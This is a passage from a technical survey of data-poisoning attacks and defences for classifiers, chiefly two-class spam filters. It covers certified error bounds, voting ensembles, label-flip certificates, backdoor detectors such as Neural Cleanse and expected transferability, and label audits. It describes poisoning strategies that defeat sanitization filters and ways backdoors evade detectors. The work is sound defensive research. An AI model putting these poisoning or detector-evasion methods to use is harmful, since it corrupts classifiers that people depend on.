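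Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data, and no example that passes the filter can have a loss above 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound is $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. An SVM's loss is at least 1 for each mistake, so no attack of this size could raise the error above about 12%.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the classifier will perform about as well on new data as on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples the classifier needs. It covers two-class poisoning because the maximum is taken over both labels and every way of dividing the poison between them.

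Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters. The sphere filter removes examples far from the centre of their class, and the slab filter removes examples far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres. They first gave the defender the true centres, which an attacker can't change. On images of the digits 1 and 7, they certified that the SVM's error would stay below 7% when the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data (about 23% of the resulting set). The strongest attack they tried produced an error of at most 4%. On images of dogs and fish, the certified limit was 10%.

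Text was much harder to protect. Adding only 3% poison to the IMDB film reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true centres. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to the task, which gives an attacker plenty of room inside the allowed region.

### When the attacker moves the class centres

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the attacker could then use the same 30% of added poison to raise the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both data sets as safe.

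The attack moves a class's centre towards the poison. If the clean classes are equal in size and poison equal to 30% of the clean data all goes under one label, it makes up $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$ of that class and moves the centre 37.5% of the way towards itself. This also turns the line between the two centres, so the slab filter measures distance in the wrong direction. The attacker can then place poison well beyond the other class's centre without the filter removing it.

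Ordinary mislabelling of both classes also weakens these filters, though less severely. In attack (2000, 4000), the spam centre moves 31.2% of the way towards genuine ham and the ham centre moves 18.8% of the way towards genuine spam, which halves the distance between them. On average, mislabelled ham is now 68.8% of the original distance between the class centres from the spam centre, down from 100%, while genuine spam is 31.2% of that distance away, up from zero.

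Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the strongest attack on these moving filters needs at most four distinct poisoned points, two in each class. Calculating their bound requires the clean data, so they recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage. A defender whose data is already poisoned could test a filter on similar public data but couldn't certify their own classifier this way.

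### One poisoned point in each class

A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that an attacker may need even fewer distinct points. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* proved that two are enough against a two-class SVM or logistic regression, with one in each class. The attacker may need many copies of each, but never more poison in total than a more varied attack would use.

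A poisoned example shifts an SVM in proportion to the example's features, unless the SVM already classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin, in which case it has no effect. A hundred poisoned examples that share a label and do shift the SVM therefore have the same effect as a hundred copies of their average. If the filter's allowed region for that label is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, the average also passes the filter. The attacker therefore needs only one distinct point for each label they poison.

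The theorem assumes that the allowed region stays fixed, whereas a real filter changes with the poison. Koh and colleagues argue that this usually helps the attacker, because examples packed closely together pass many filters. For instance, a filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour won't flag a poisoned email with five near-copies. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, since the attacker can add slight variations.

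With 3% added poison, the attacks raised the SVM's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews, whichever of the five tested filters the defender used. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method, which a real attacker might not.

One of Koh and colleagues' attacks deliberately put more of the poison in the smaller class. About 30% of the 4,137 Enron emails are spam, so 3% added poison comes to roughly 87 emails labelled spam and 37 labelled ham, which make up 6.5% and 1.3% of their classes. The defender removed 5% of each class. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned email as more suspicious than any clean one would have missed about 20 of the spam-labelled ones and removed about 110 clean ham emails.

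The paper also warns that stronger regularisation can make an SVM easier to poison, because the classifier becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples. Regularisation looks like a natural defence because it adds a penalty in training that limits the influence of any one example.

This work encouraged research on certificates that don't depend on a filter. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the work as one reason for the growing interest in such certificates.

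### Voting by separately trained models

One way to get a certificate is to let each label influence only a small part of the classifier. Partition ensembles such as DPA do this by training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote. Levine and Feizi introduced a version for flipped labels in 2021, in which the defender sorts the examples without looking at their labels and then divides them up. Flipping a label leaves every example in the same part, so the flip can affect only one model.

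If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction is safe against

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flipped labels. Here $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The division by two is there because a model that changes its vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

If an ensemble of 250 models votes 180 to 70 for spam and ties go to spam, the verdict is safe against 55 flipped labels, which could at worst produce a tie of 125 to 125. If ties go to ham, it is safe against 54. Each flip affects only one model. If the defender had used the labels to split the data, a flip could move an email from one part to another and change two models, so the guarantee would cover only 27 flips.

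The certificate is useful even if the training set is already poisoned. It guarantees the same prediction for every set of labels that differs from the current one in at most 55 places. If at most 55 labels are wrong, the correct set is one of these, so an ensemble trained on it would also have predicted spam. The attacker therefore didn't cause the prediction, though it could still be wrong.

The guarantee is far too small for an attack like (2000, 4000). To survive 6,000 flips, the winning class would need a lead of 12,000 votes, which requires at least 12,000 models. With 23,486 training emails, each model would learn from about two. The sorted version also protects only against flipped labels, because adding an email could shift the emails after it into different parts. Assigning each email to a part by its own content would avoid this problem.

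### How accurate are the ensembles?

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of two partition ensembles, DPA and finite aggregation, on images. They used only five models in each to save computing time. Finite aggregation gives each model more data by letting the training sets overlap. Its code wasn't available, so they approximated it by training each model on its own part of the training data and the next part.

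| Data | One network, clean data | DPA, clean data | Finite aggregation, clean data | One network, strongest attack | DPA, strongest attack | Finite aggregation, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 82.7% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 80.4% | 84.1% | 74.3% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| STL-10 | 90.3% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 81.9% |

The ensembles worked well on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from few examples. On the photographs, they lost between 2 and 7 points of accuracy on clean data, and they gave no real protection on STL-10, where each model had only about 600 training images. The joint mixture defence was more accurate than both ensembles under the strongest attack on all three data sets.

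This kind of attack spreads the poison at random, so splitting the data leaves each model's training set with about the same contamination rate as the whole. Any improvement has to come from the models making different mistakes. The certificates would also be weak, since even when five models all agree, their prediction is guaranteed against only two flipped labels.

### Counting the flips each model can survive

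The basic certificate assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the majority vote. In the example of 180 to 70, an attacker has to change 56 models' votes if ties go to spam. If each of those models needs three flips, the attack takes 168 flips, so the verdict is safe against 167 flips instead of 55.

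This changes the advice on how many models to use, because a smaller ensemble can withstand more flips. On CIFAR-10, the prediction for the median correctly classified image could withstand 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it could withstand 356 flips with 12 models and only 82 with 1,200. These figures come from very wide neural networks with strong regularisation. More models did help when the regularisation was weak.

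Sometimes a single model had the highest certified accuracy, which is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right and provably would still get right after the attack. On the digits 1 and 7, one model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble's fell to zero.

For two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues can find the exact number of flips with simple arithmetic. If the regularisation in an SVM is strong enough, every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. The score of a new email is then

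$$\sum_i y_i\, Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is its similarity to training email $i$, and $y_i$ is $+1$ for a spam label and $-1$ for a ham label. A positive score means spam.

Suppose the spam-labelled emails contribute 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 to the score, and the ham-labelled ones contribute −3 and −3, for a total of 9. Flipping the label on one of the 4s lowers the score by 8, to 1, and flipping the other lowers it to −7. The attacker can't do better than flipping the largest contributions first, so changing the verdict takes two flips.

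Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy somewhat on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that their models remained competitive. The certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks and approximates real ones more closely as they get wider. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used this method without an ensemble to certify some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels.

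### Certifying many predictions at once

Their method speeds up an earlier one from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024). That paper deals mainly with networks that classify the points of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. Sabanayagam and colleagues treat the attacker's choice of label flips and the network's training as one large optimisation problem and solve it exactly. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so most of their experiments used ten labelled examples per class.

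A defender can certify predictions one at a time or together. A certificate for one prediction assumes the attacker chooses the label flips that would harm that prediction most. But the attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole training set, and flips that change one prediction may not change another. A collective certificate therefore gives the largest number of predictions that a single set of flips could change.

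On a two-class set of research papers, when the attacker could flip 20% of the labels (four out of 20), individual certificates couldn't guarantee any predictions for the graph networks. The collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same under any such attack, for every network compared. For a spam filter, individual certificates are suited to defending against an attacker who wants to block one particular email, and collective certificates to defending against one who wants to lower overall accuracy.

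Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that the guarantees sometimes levelled off, though they don't know why. On the same data, raising the attacker's share of the labels from 20% to 25% reduced the certified share of predictions by only 0.8 points for two of the networks.

### How few flips can change one prediction?

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who doesn't know how the victim trains a linear classifier. It looks for the smallest number of flipped labels that would let some linear classifier fit all the training labels and give one chosen test example the attacker's preferred label. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast exact method that works on every large data set is unlikely to exist, and it calculates lower and upper bounds on the number instead.

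The lower limit comes from splitting the training set into small parts, solving the problem exactly for each and adding up the answers. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the test example with the attacker's label, training a classifier and counting the original training examples it gets wrong, because flipping those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly.

In one case, changing two of about 1,400 labels caused a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 4. Across 15 data sets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels to 32%. The lower limits were much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the 15.

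The high upper limits don't show that a classifier is safe. No linear classifier fits every label in messy data, and this method counts each misfit as a label the attacker has to flip. An ordinary classifier tolerates some training errors, so far fewer flips may change its prediction. On one set of film reviews, the upper limit averaged 1,758 flips, while a rival method that used knowledge of the victim's model found sets averaging 67 flips. For the same reason, even the lower limit doesn't certify a classifier that makes mistakes on its training data.

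### Separate budgets for ham and spam

These certificates all assume a limit on the total amount of poison, with no separate limit for each class. They therefore cover every split between ham and spam, including splits that the inventory of label sources may have ruled out. The gain from separate limits would depend on the certificate.

The basic partition ensemble would gain nothing. It treats any flip, from ham to spam or from spam to ham, as able to change a model's vote, so only the total number of flips matters.

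The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues could become tighter. With separate limits $\varepsilon_h$ and $\varepsilon_s$ on poison labelled ham and spam, the defender could replace the second term with

$$\varepsilon_h \max_{x \in F_{\text{ham}}} \ell(\theta; x, \text{ham}) + \varepsilon_s \max_{x \in F_{\text{spam}}} \ell(\theta; x, \text{spam})$$

In the earlier example, the worst possible loss was 0.3 and the bound was 0.12. Suppose that only a spam-labelled email can cause a loss that high, and that a ham-labelled email can cause a loss of at most 0.1. If at most 0.05 of the total poison of 0.3 can be labelled spam, the bound falls to $0.03 + 0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.07$.

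It would also be easy to add separate budgets to Sabanayagam and colleagues' optimisation problem by replacing the single limit on flips with one for each direction. With ten labelled examples in each class, a total budget of ten flips allows the attacker to relabel an entire class. Limits of five in each direction would prevent this.

The largest gain may come from the exact SVM certificate. If similarities are never negative, as with word counts, only spam-labelled emails support a spam verdict, and changing a ham label to spam strengthens it. To check a spam verdict on data that may already be poisoned, the defender therefore only needs to consider how many spam labels could be wrong. In the example with a score of 9, the verdict is safe if at most one spam label is wrong, even if a hundred ham labels are also wrong. The defender couldn't guarantee the verdict with a single limit of 101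 flips across both classes.

If the attacker added emails instead of relabelling existing ones, the defender would subtract each suspect contribution once, not twice. The same verdict would then be safe against two added emails, since $9 - 4 - 4 = 1$.

When only the spam set can contain poison, this reasoning lets the defender certify every ham verdict, because correcting or removing wrongly labelled spam could only push the score further towards ham. The defender would then need to check only the emails that the filter marks as spam.

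## Backdoors aimed at both classes

Certificates against flipped labels don't cover the usual kind of backdoor, because the attacker also adds a chosen pattern, or trigger, to some training examples. An attacker could plant two backdoors in a spam filter, one that makes it label spam as ham and another that makes it label ham as spam. An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss both. A defender who bought the finished filter may not have the training data, and would then have to look for the backdoors in the model itself.

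### Why common detectors need many classes

Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean inputs from other classes to that class. A backdoor lets a small trigger move inputs into the attacker's target class, so the defender flags the class whose change is much smaller than the others, as the target's usually is.

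With only two classes, there is no odd one out, as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, point out. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, measures how far each change's size lies from the median size. It divides this distance by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and flags an unusually small change with a score above 2. Suppose the two sizes are 10 and 50. The median is 30 and both sizes are 20 away from it, so both scores are

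$$\frac{20}{1.4826 \times 20} = 0.67$$

Any two different sizes give the same score, so the detector can never raise an alarm.

A fixed size cut-off would avoid this comparison, but the right cut-off depends on the task. For example, reconstructed patches are generally larger in larger images, whether or not there is a backdoor. To choose a cut-off, the defender would need clean classifiers trained for the same task.

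If both classes are targets, both changes may be small, and neither can serve as a clean baseline. Adding a few classes doesn't solve this. Xiang and colleagues tested an older detector on classifiers with five classes. It found the backdoor in all ten classifiers that had one target class, but in none of the ten that had two.

### Expected transferability

Xiang and colleagues instead examine each class alone, using a statistic they call expected transferability (ET). It measures how often a change that flips the verdict on one example also flips the verdict on another example of the same class. For each class, the defender:

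1. Takes one clean image and searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's verdict on it.
2. Applies this change to the other clean images of the class and records which verdicts flip.
3. Repeats the search from new random starting points, adding any further images that flip, until four searches in a row add none.
4. Does the same for every clean image of the class, and averages the shares of other images that flipped.

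If the average is above one half, the defender concludes that the *other* class is a backdoor target.

Searches rarely find the exact smallest change, so the formal definition allows a margin $\varepsilon$. Let $T_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of same-class images that flip under at least one change that also flips $x$ and is at most $\varepsilon$ larger than the smallest such change. For two images $X$ and $Y$ drawn independently from class $i$,

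$$\text{ET}_i = P\big(Y \in T_\varepsilon(X)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and the defender has four clean cat photographs.

| Cat photograph | Others that its changes flip to "dog" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3/3 |
| B | A, C, D | 3/3 |
| C | A, B | 2/3 |
| D | A | 1/3 |

The average share is 0.75, so "dog" appears to be a target. The defender then tests four dog photographs separately. If only one of the 12 possible transfers between them works, the average is 0.08, so "cat" does not appear to be a target.

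### Why the threshold is one half

A pair of images can have transfers in both directions, in one direction or in neither. These cases contribute 1, ½ and 0 to the average. If $P_{\text{MT}}$ is the probability of transfer in both directions (the mutual-transfer probability) and $P_{\text{NT}}$ the probability of transfer in neither (the non-transfer probability), then

$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{MT}} + \tfrac12(1 - P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}})$$

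Four of the six pairs of cat photographs have mutual transfer, and only the pair C and D has no transfer in either direction. The formula gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\tfrac46 - \tfrac16) = 0.75$, as before.

ET is therefore above one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. Without a backdoor, mutual transfer should be rare. If one image needs a larger change than another, the smallest change that flips the easier image is too small to flip the harder one, so transfer works in at most one direction. Xiang and colleagues prove that the probability of mutual transfer falls to zero as the margin $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which keeps ET at or below one half. They also argue that most pairs in a clean classifier have no transfer, because different images usually need different changes. In tests on six clean classifiers, flipping two images with one shared change usually took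 a larger change than flipping either image alone.

With a backdoor, the trigger flips nearly every image of the class, so changes that resemble it transfer in both directions. ET is 1 if the trigger works on every image and its size is at most $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee for clean classifiers requires a small margin, but the one for backdoors requires a margin at least as large as the trigger. The case for using one half in practice therefore rests largely on experiments.

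### Results with one target and with two

Xiang and colleagues built two-class problems from six image collections and trained one poisoned classifier for each problem and type of trigger. The triggers were either faint changes to pixel values or small patches covering part of the image. The defender had 20 clean images per class. Detection counted as successful only if the defender identified every target class.

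| Images | Trigger | Target classes | Contamination rate of each target class | Successful detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Faint change | Both | 9.1% | 45 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faint change | Both | 23.0% | 18 of 20 |
| STL-10 | Faint change | Both | 28.6% | 16 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | Both | 9.1% | 45 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | Both | 9.1% | 20 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | Patch | Both | 9.1% | 19 of 20 |
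| TinyImageNet | Faint change | One | 23.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Faint change | One | 14.3% | 20 of 20 |
| MNIST | Faint change | One | 14.3% | 20 of 20 |
| STL-10 | Patch | One | 23.1% | 19 of 20 |

The test succeeded on 163 of 170 classifiers with two targets (96%) and 76 of 80 with one (95%). The two groups use different image collections and triggers, so comparing these rates doesn't isolate the effect of a second backdoor, but the results show that the method can handle two targets.

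On 145 clean classifiers, the search for faint changes raised no false alarms and the search for patches raised 14. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would run both searches, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the false alarms occur because some classes have a distinctive feature small enough to fit in a patch, which works like a natural trigger. The searches missed backdoors mostly because they failed to recover the main features of the real trigger.

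The two backdoors in each classifier used equal numbers of poisoned images, so these experiments don't test backdoors of unequal strength. Judging each class separately should help, because a strong backdoor into one class can't mask a weak one into the other by shifting a shared baseline. But a weak backdoor might work too rarely to push ET above one half, whereas every trigger in the experiments worked on at least 80% of test images.

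The two triggers also differed in shape or colour. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that use a separate trigger for each target from those that use a single trigger whose target depends on the input's true class. With two classes, a single trigger of this kind would flip every classification. ET could in principle detect this kind of backdoor too, because it tests each direction separately, but Xiang and colleagues did not try it.

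The method needs some clean images, but this is a small requirement compared with trusting a whole class. On CIFAR-10, with two clean images per class, it caught about 80% of the backdoors that used faint changes and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean classifiers. For handwritten digits, Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing the clean images with artificial ones generated from the suspect classifier. This missed only one target class, but they expect more complicated images to require better generation methods.

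### Backdoors with several source and target classes

The ET test also works with more than two classes if the defender treats all classes except the suspected target as one group. It found every backdoor in the five-class experiment, with no false alarms on ten clean classifiers.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is a detector for backdoors in which a single trigger sends several source classes to different targets. The defender reconstructs a trigger for each ordered pair of source and target classes, then tests whether each trigger also works for other pairs. If several pairs share a real backdoor, their triggers should work well for one another and badly for the remaining pairs. The defender selects the group of pairs that best fits this pattern and checks whether its triggers are unusually small compared with those of the remaining pairs.

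On CIFAR-10, this method flagged 85% to 95% of classifiers with several targets and passed 90% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged 55% of classifiers with one target, but only 20% to 30% of those with more. In a separate test with three triggers, each with its own target, an extended version of the new method flagged all ten poisoned classifiers and found 28 of the 30 triggers.

The method still needs unattacked pairs for comparison. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, and a single trigger can use at most ten of them because each source class can have only one target. Two classes form only two pairs, so an attack on both would leave none for comparison. The defender also needs 10 to 20 clean images per class. Xiang, Xiong and Li poisoned the same number of images from every source class, so they did not test attacks of unequal strength either.

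Other detectors avoid comparing classes. *CLIBE* (2024) checks whether a small change to a text classifier's weights redirects many inputs to one label. It scores the classifier by its most suspicious label, so a second backdoor doesn't hide the first. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests an attack that targets all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. Four of the method's five versions separated poisoned and clean models perfectly, while SODA, a detector that looks for outlier classes, scored 0.14 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

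Outlier detection is still common, however. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) made such detectors more sensitive by suppressing each class's normal features during the search for a trigger. Their method needs ten clean images per class, and they tested it mainly on backdoors with one target class.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis also introduced an attack that uses both correctly and falsely labeled poison. Some images with the trigger are given the target class's label, while an equal number of images with the trigger from uninvolved classes keep their correct labels. This teaches the model to respond to the trigger only in the chosen source class. For one patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the success rate of their best detector from 96% to 70%. It needs at least three classes, since a two-class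 problem has no uninvolved class. They did not vary the balance between false and correct labels in their main tests.

A defender can also try to repair a suspect model without identifying the targets. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) limits the strength of signals inside the network and makes no assumptions about the number of source or target classes. The method was generally effective against backdoors with one source and one target class, and against those that made the model mislabel each class as the next one.

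### Auditing labels before training

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. For models that learn from images and captions, *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need to know the attack's targets. When there were two targets, the detector rated a poisoned image-caption pair as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98.5% of the time.

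Some backdoor attacks change only labels, leaving no altered images to find. Dey and Islam (2026) studied one in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. After training with false labels on 3% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the classifier labeled 99.7% of truck images "deer" when they contained a trigger that appeared in none of the training images. Of the 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer", so the other 291 poisoned images were spread across other labels.

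The defender in this study has no clean subset and doesn't know which classes are involved. Dey and Islam kept the audit the same and changed only the features it used. The audit scored each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. They measured the chance that a mislabelled image scored higher than a correctly labelled one, for a backdoor that turned dogs into cats:

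| Source of the features | Chance of ranking the mislabelled image higher |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, an image network trained without labels | 96.7% |
| Same classifier trained on clean labels | 99.5% |

The last row is a control, since a defender with clean labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that the classifier's features were poor because it had learned the false labels. This supports the earlier finding that self-supervised features help nearest-neighbour cleaning.

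Their most effective audit compared each image with the average features of every class. If $f_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\tilde y_i$ the image's given label, the score is

$$p(i) = \max_c\, f_i \cdot \mu_c - f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde y_i}$$

A high score means another class fits the image better. To reduce the effect of poison on the averages, the defender drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and then recalculates the averages. Dey and Islam then deleted the suspect images and retrained the classifier. They compared the result with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned classifier's features for unusual examples in each class.

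| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

That 24.3% is still well above the 6.1% of dogs with the trigger that a classifier trained on clean labels classified as "cat". The audit worked better for trucks because no truck resembled deer closely enough for at least half of its neighbours to be labelled "deer". For dogs and cats, 265 images resembled the other class that closely.

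A better detection score didn't always produce a safer classifier. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored slightly higher than the class-average audit at detecting mislabelled images (95.9% versus 95.1%). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the backdoor succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the class-average audit. The detection score reflects how the whole training set is ranked, while the defender deletes only the top-ranked images.

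The class-average audit was also easier to evade. When the attacker chose labels to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them, while the nearest-neighbour audit found 58.5% of the same labels. Switching to an audit the attacker hadn't targeted still didn't clearly improve the retrained classifier.

Dey and Islam tested one dataset with ten classes and always changed 3% of the labels, so their results don't cover two-class problems or different attack strengths. Random mislabelling in a two-class problem moves the class averages closer together, as it did with the outlier filters, but doesn't change which emails look most out of place. Because the audit rescales each average to the same length, unequal contamination of the two classes could still shift the dividing line. An attacker who chose the emails deliberately could also change which ones look most out of place.

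The approach also depends on features that suit the data. DINOv2 already classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours, but Dey and Islam warn that it may not group medical scans or satellite images nearly as well.

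## Testing a defence against two-class attacks

Few of the experiments described so far varied how the attacker divided the poison between the classes, and many gave a single result for each attack. A researcher who starts with clean data and adds the poison can measure far more than a defender can, because the researcher knows which labels are false. A test of a two-class defence could go like this:

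1. Set aside a clean test set with plenty of examples of each class, and don't use it until the end.
2. Choose a few total amounts of poison. Divide each total between the two labels in several ways, including all of it under either label. Add a run with no poison.
3. Insert the poison before splitting off any validation data, so that the validation labels are poisoned too.
4. Clean the data and train the classifier. Train a second classifier on the same data without cleaning it.
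5. Record the test error for each class, and the detection and false-removal rates for each label.
6. Repeat everything several times with fresh poison, new splits of the data and new random starting points.
7. Run the test again with an attacker who knows the defence.

### A grid of attacks

The table applies step 2 to the spam experiments. Within each row, every attack adds the same number of emails, so the row shows the effect of dividing them differently. The table gives the SVM's accuracy after the joint mixture defence for the attacks that Li and colleagues ran. With no attack, this accuracy was 96.8%.

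| Total poison | All labelled spam | One-third labelled ham | Half labelled ham | Two-thirds labelled ham | All labelled ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | (0, 3000): 94.3% | (1000, 2000): 92.8% | (1500, 1500): not run | (2000, 1000): 94.3% | (3000, 0): not run |
| 6,000 | (0, 6000): 93.3% | (2000, 4000): 90.0% | (3000, 3000): not run | (4000, 2000): 87.3% | (6000, 0): not run |

The last column is the most serious gap, because accuracy at 6,000 emails falls steadily as more of the poison is labelled ham, and the published results don't show whether it would keep falling.

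The two classes are almost the same size in this experiment. If one were much smaller, the researcher should also compare attacks with equal contamination rates.

Repeating all ten attacks and the clean run five times would take 55 runs. Li and colleagues reported that cleaning took 78 seconds after attack (1000, 1000). At that rate, cleaning for all 55 runs would take about 72 minutes. Larger attacks would probably take longer, and training the classifiers would add to the total, but the experiment would still be practical.

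Tests of a defence against two-class attacks should include moderate attacks as well as large ones. Miller and colleagues point out in their review of adversarial learning that adding more poison can make an attack easier to detect. The most damaging amount may therefore be well below the most the attacker could add.

### What an average hides

Averaged over the 12 TREC attacks, the SVM's accuracy was 78.8% without a defence and 79.1% with the clean-class mixture defence. The averages are close because gains on some attacks offset losses on others. The defence raised accuracy by 12.3 points at (2000, 1000) and lowered it by 18.0 points at (0, 6000).

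Combining the two labels in one rate hides just as much about how the defence performed on each. At (4000, 2000), the joint defence found 81.4% of the poison, or about 4,885 of the 6,000 emails. It might have found all the mislabelled ham and 72% of the mislabelled spam, or all the mislabelled spam and only 44% of the mislabelled ham. The 11.3% false-removal rate is consistent with removing about 11% of each genuine class, or 23% of the genuine ham and no genuine spam.

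The SVM's accuracy of 87.3% after that attack is equally ambiguous. With equal numbers of ham and spam in the test set, a filter would have this accuracy if it blocked 2% of ham and missed 23.4% of spam, or if it blocked 23.4% of ham and missed 2% of spam. Few people would keep using the second filter, because it would hide almost a quarter of their legitimate mail.

Even separate error rates can miss a targeted attack like the one in the malware study, in which case the researcher has to measure success on the targets. An average over targets can also mislead. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 photographs of planes, trying to get each one classified as each of nine other classes. They repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44%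 worked less than 40% of the time. A defence could lower the average by protecting moderately vulnerable photographs while leaving the most vulnerable ones exposed.

### When one class is rare

Overall accuracy weights each class by its share of the test set:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c \pi_c A_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ and $A_c$ is the classifier's accuracy on that class. If an attack ruins accuracy only on class $c$, overall accuracy can fall by at most $\pi_c$.

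Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound. Of about 9,600 recordings in six classes, 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the trucks in the training set. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

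The limit would have allowed a fall of up to 2.7 points. That accuracy didn't fall at all suggests that the clean network already misclassified many trucks, or that the poisoned one did slightly better on other vehicles. Dahme doesn't give the accuracy for each class, so it's hard to tell. Overall accuracy was a poor measure from the start, since a network that called every recording a car would have scored 84.4%. (The largest attack in the paper is puzzling. It flips 192 truck labels, but the training set has only about 182 trucks.)

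Dahme recommends checking each class separately or using a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier assigns each label to examples of each true class. Either would have exposed this attack. The test set also needs enough examples of any rare class. If a classifier correctly identifies 90% of 40 test trucks, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 400 trucks, it would be about 3.

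The same problem can arise with two classes. About 97% of the verified submissions in PhishTank's records were phishing sites, so a classifier that labelled everything as phishing would be about 97% accurate on them. Its balanced error would be 50%, no better than guessing.

### Runs that disagree

Poisoned examples that all carry one label can lower one error rate while making the other much worse. Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a small quantum-computing classifier, mostly in simulation, to separate network attacks from harmless traffic. They relabelled some attacks as harmless and trained the classifier from five random starting points. The error rates below are for the run with the best validation accuracy.

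| Attack labels flipped | Attacks missed | False alarms | Mean accuracy over five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 86.8% | 8.3 points |
| 10% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 90.2% | 8.8 points |
| 15% | 38.7% | 2.8% | 76.4% | 0.8 points |

Someone who watched only the false alarms would think that the detector was getting better.

The spread between runs matters as much as the averages. With clean labels, mean accuracy was 85.5%, but every run scored near either 92% or 75%. When results fall into groups like this, a researcher should report each run, because the mean isn't close to any of them.

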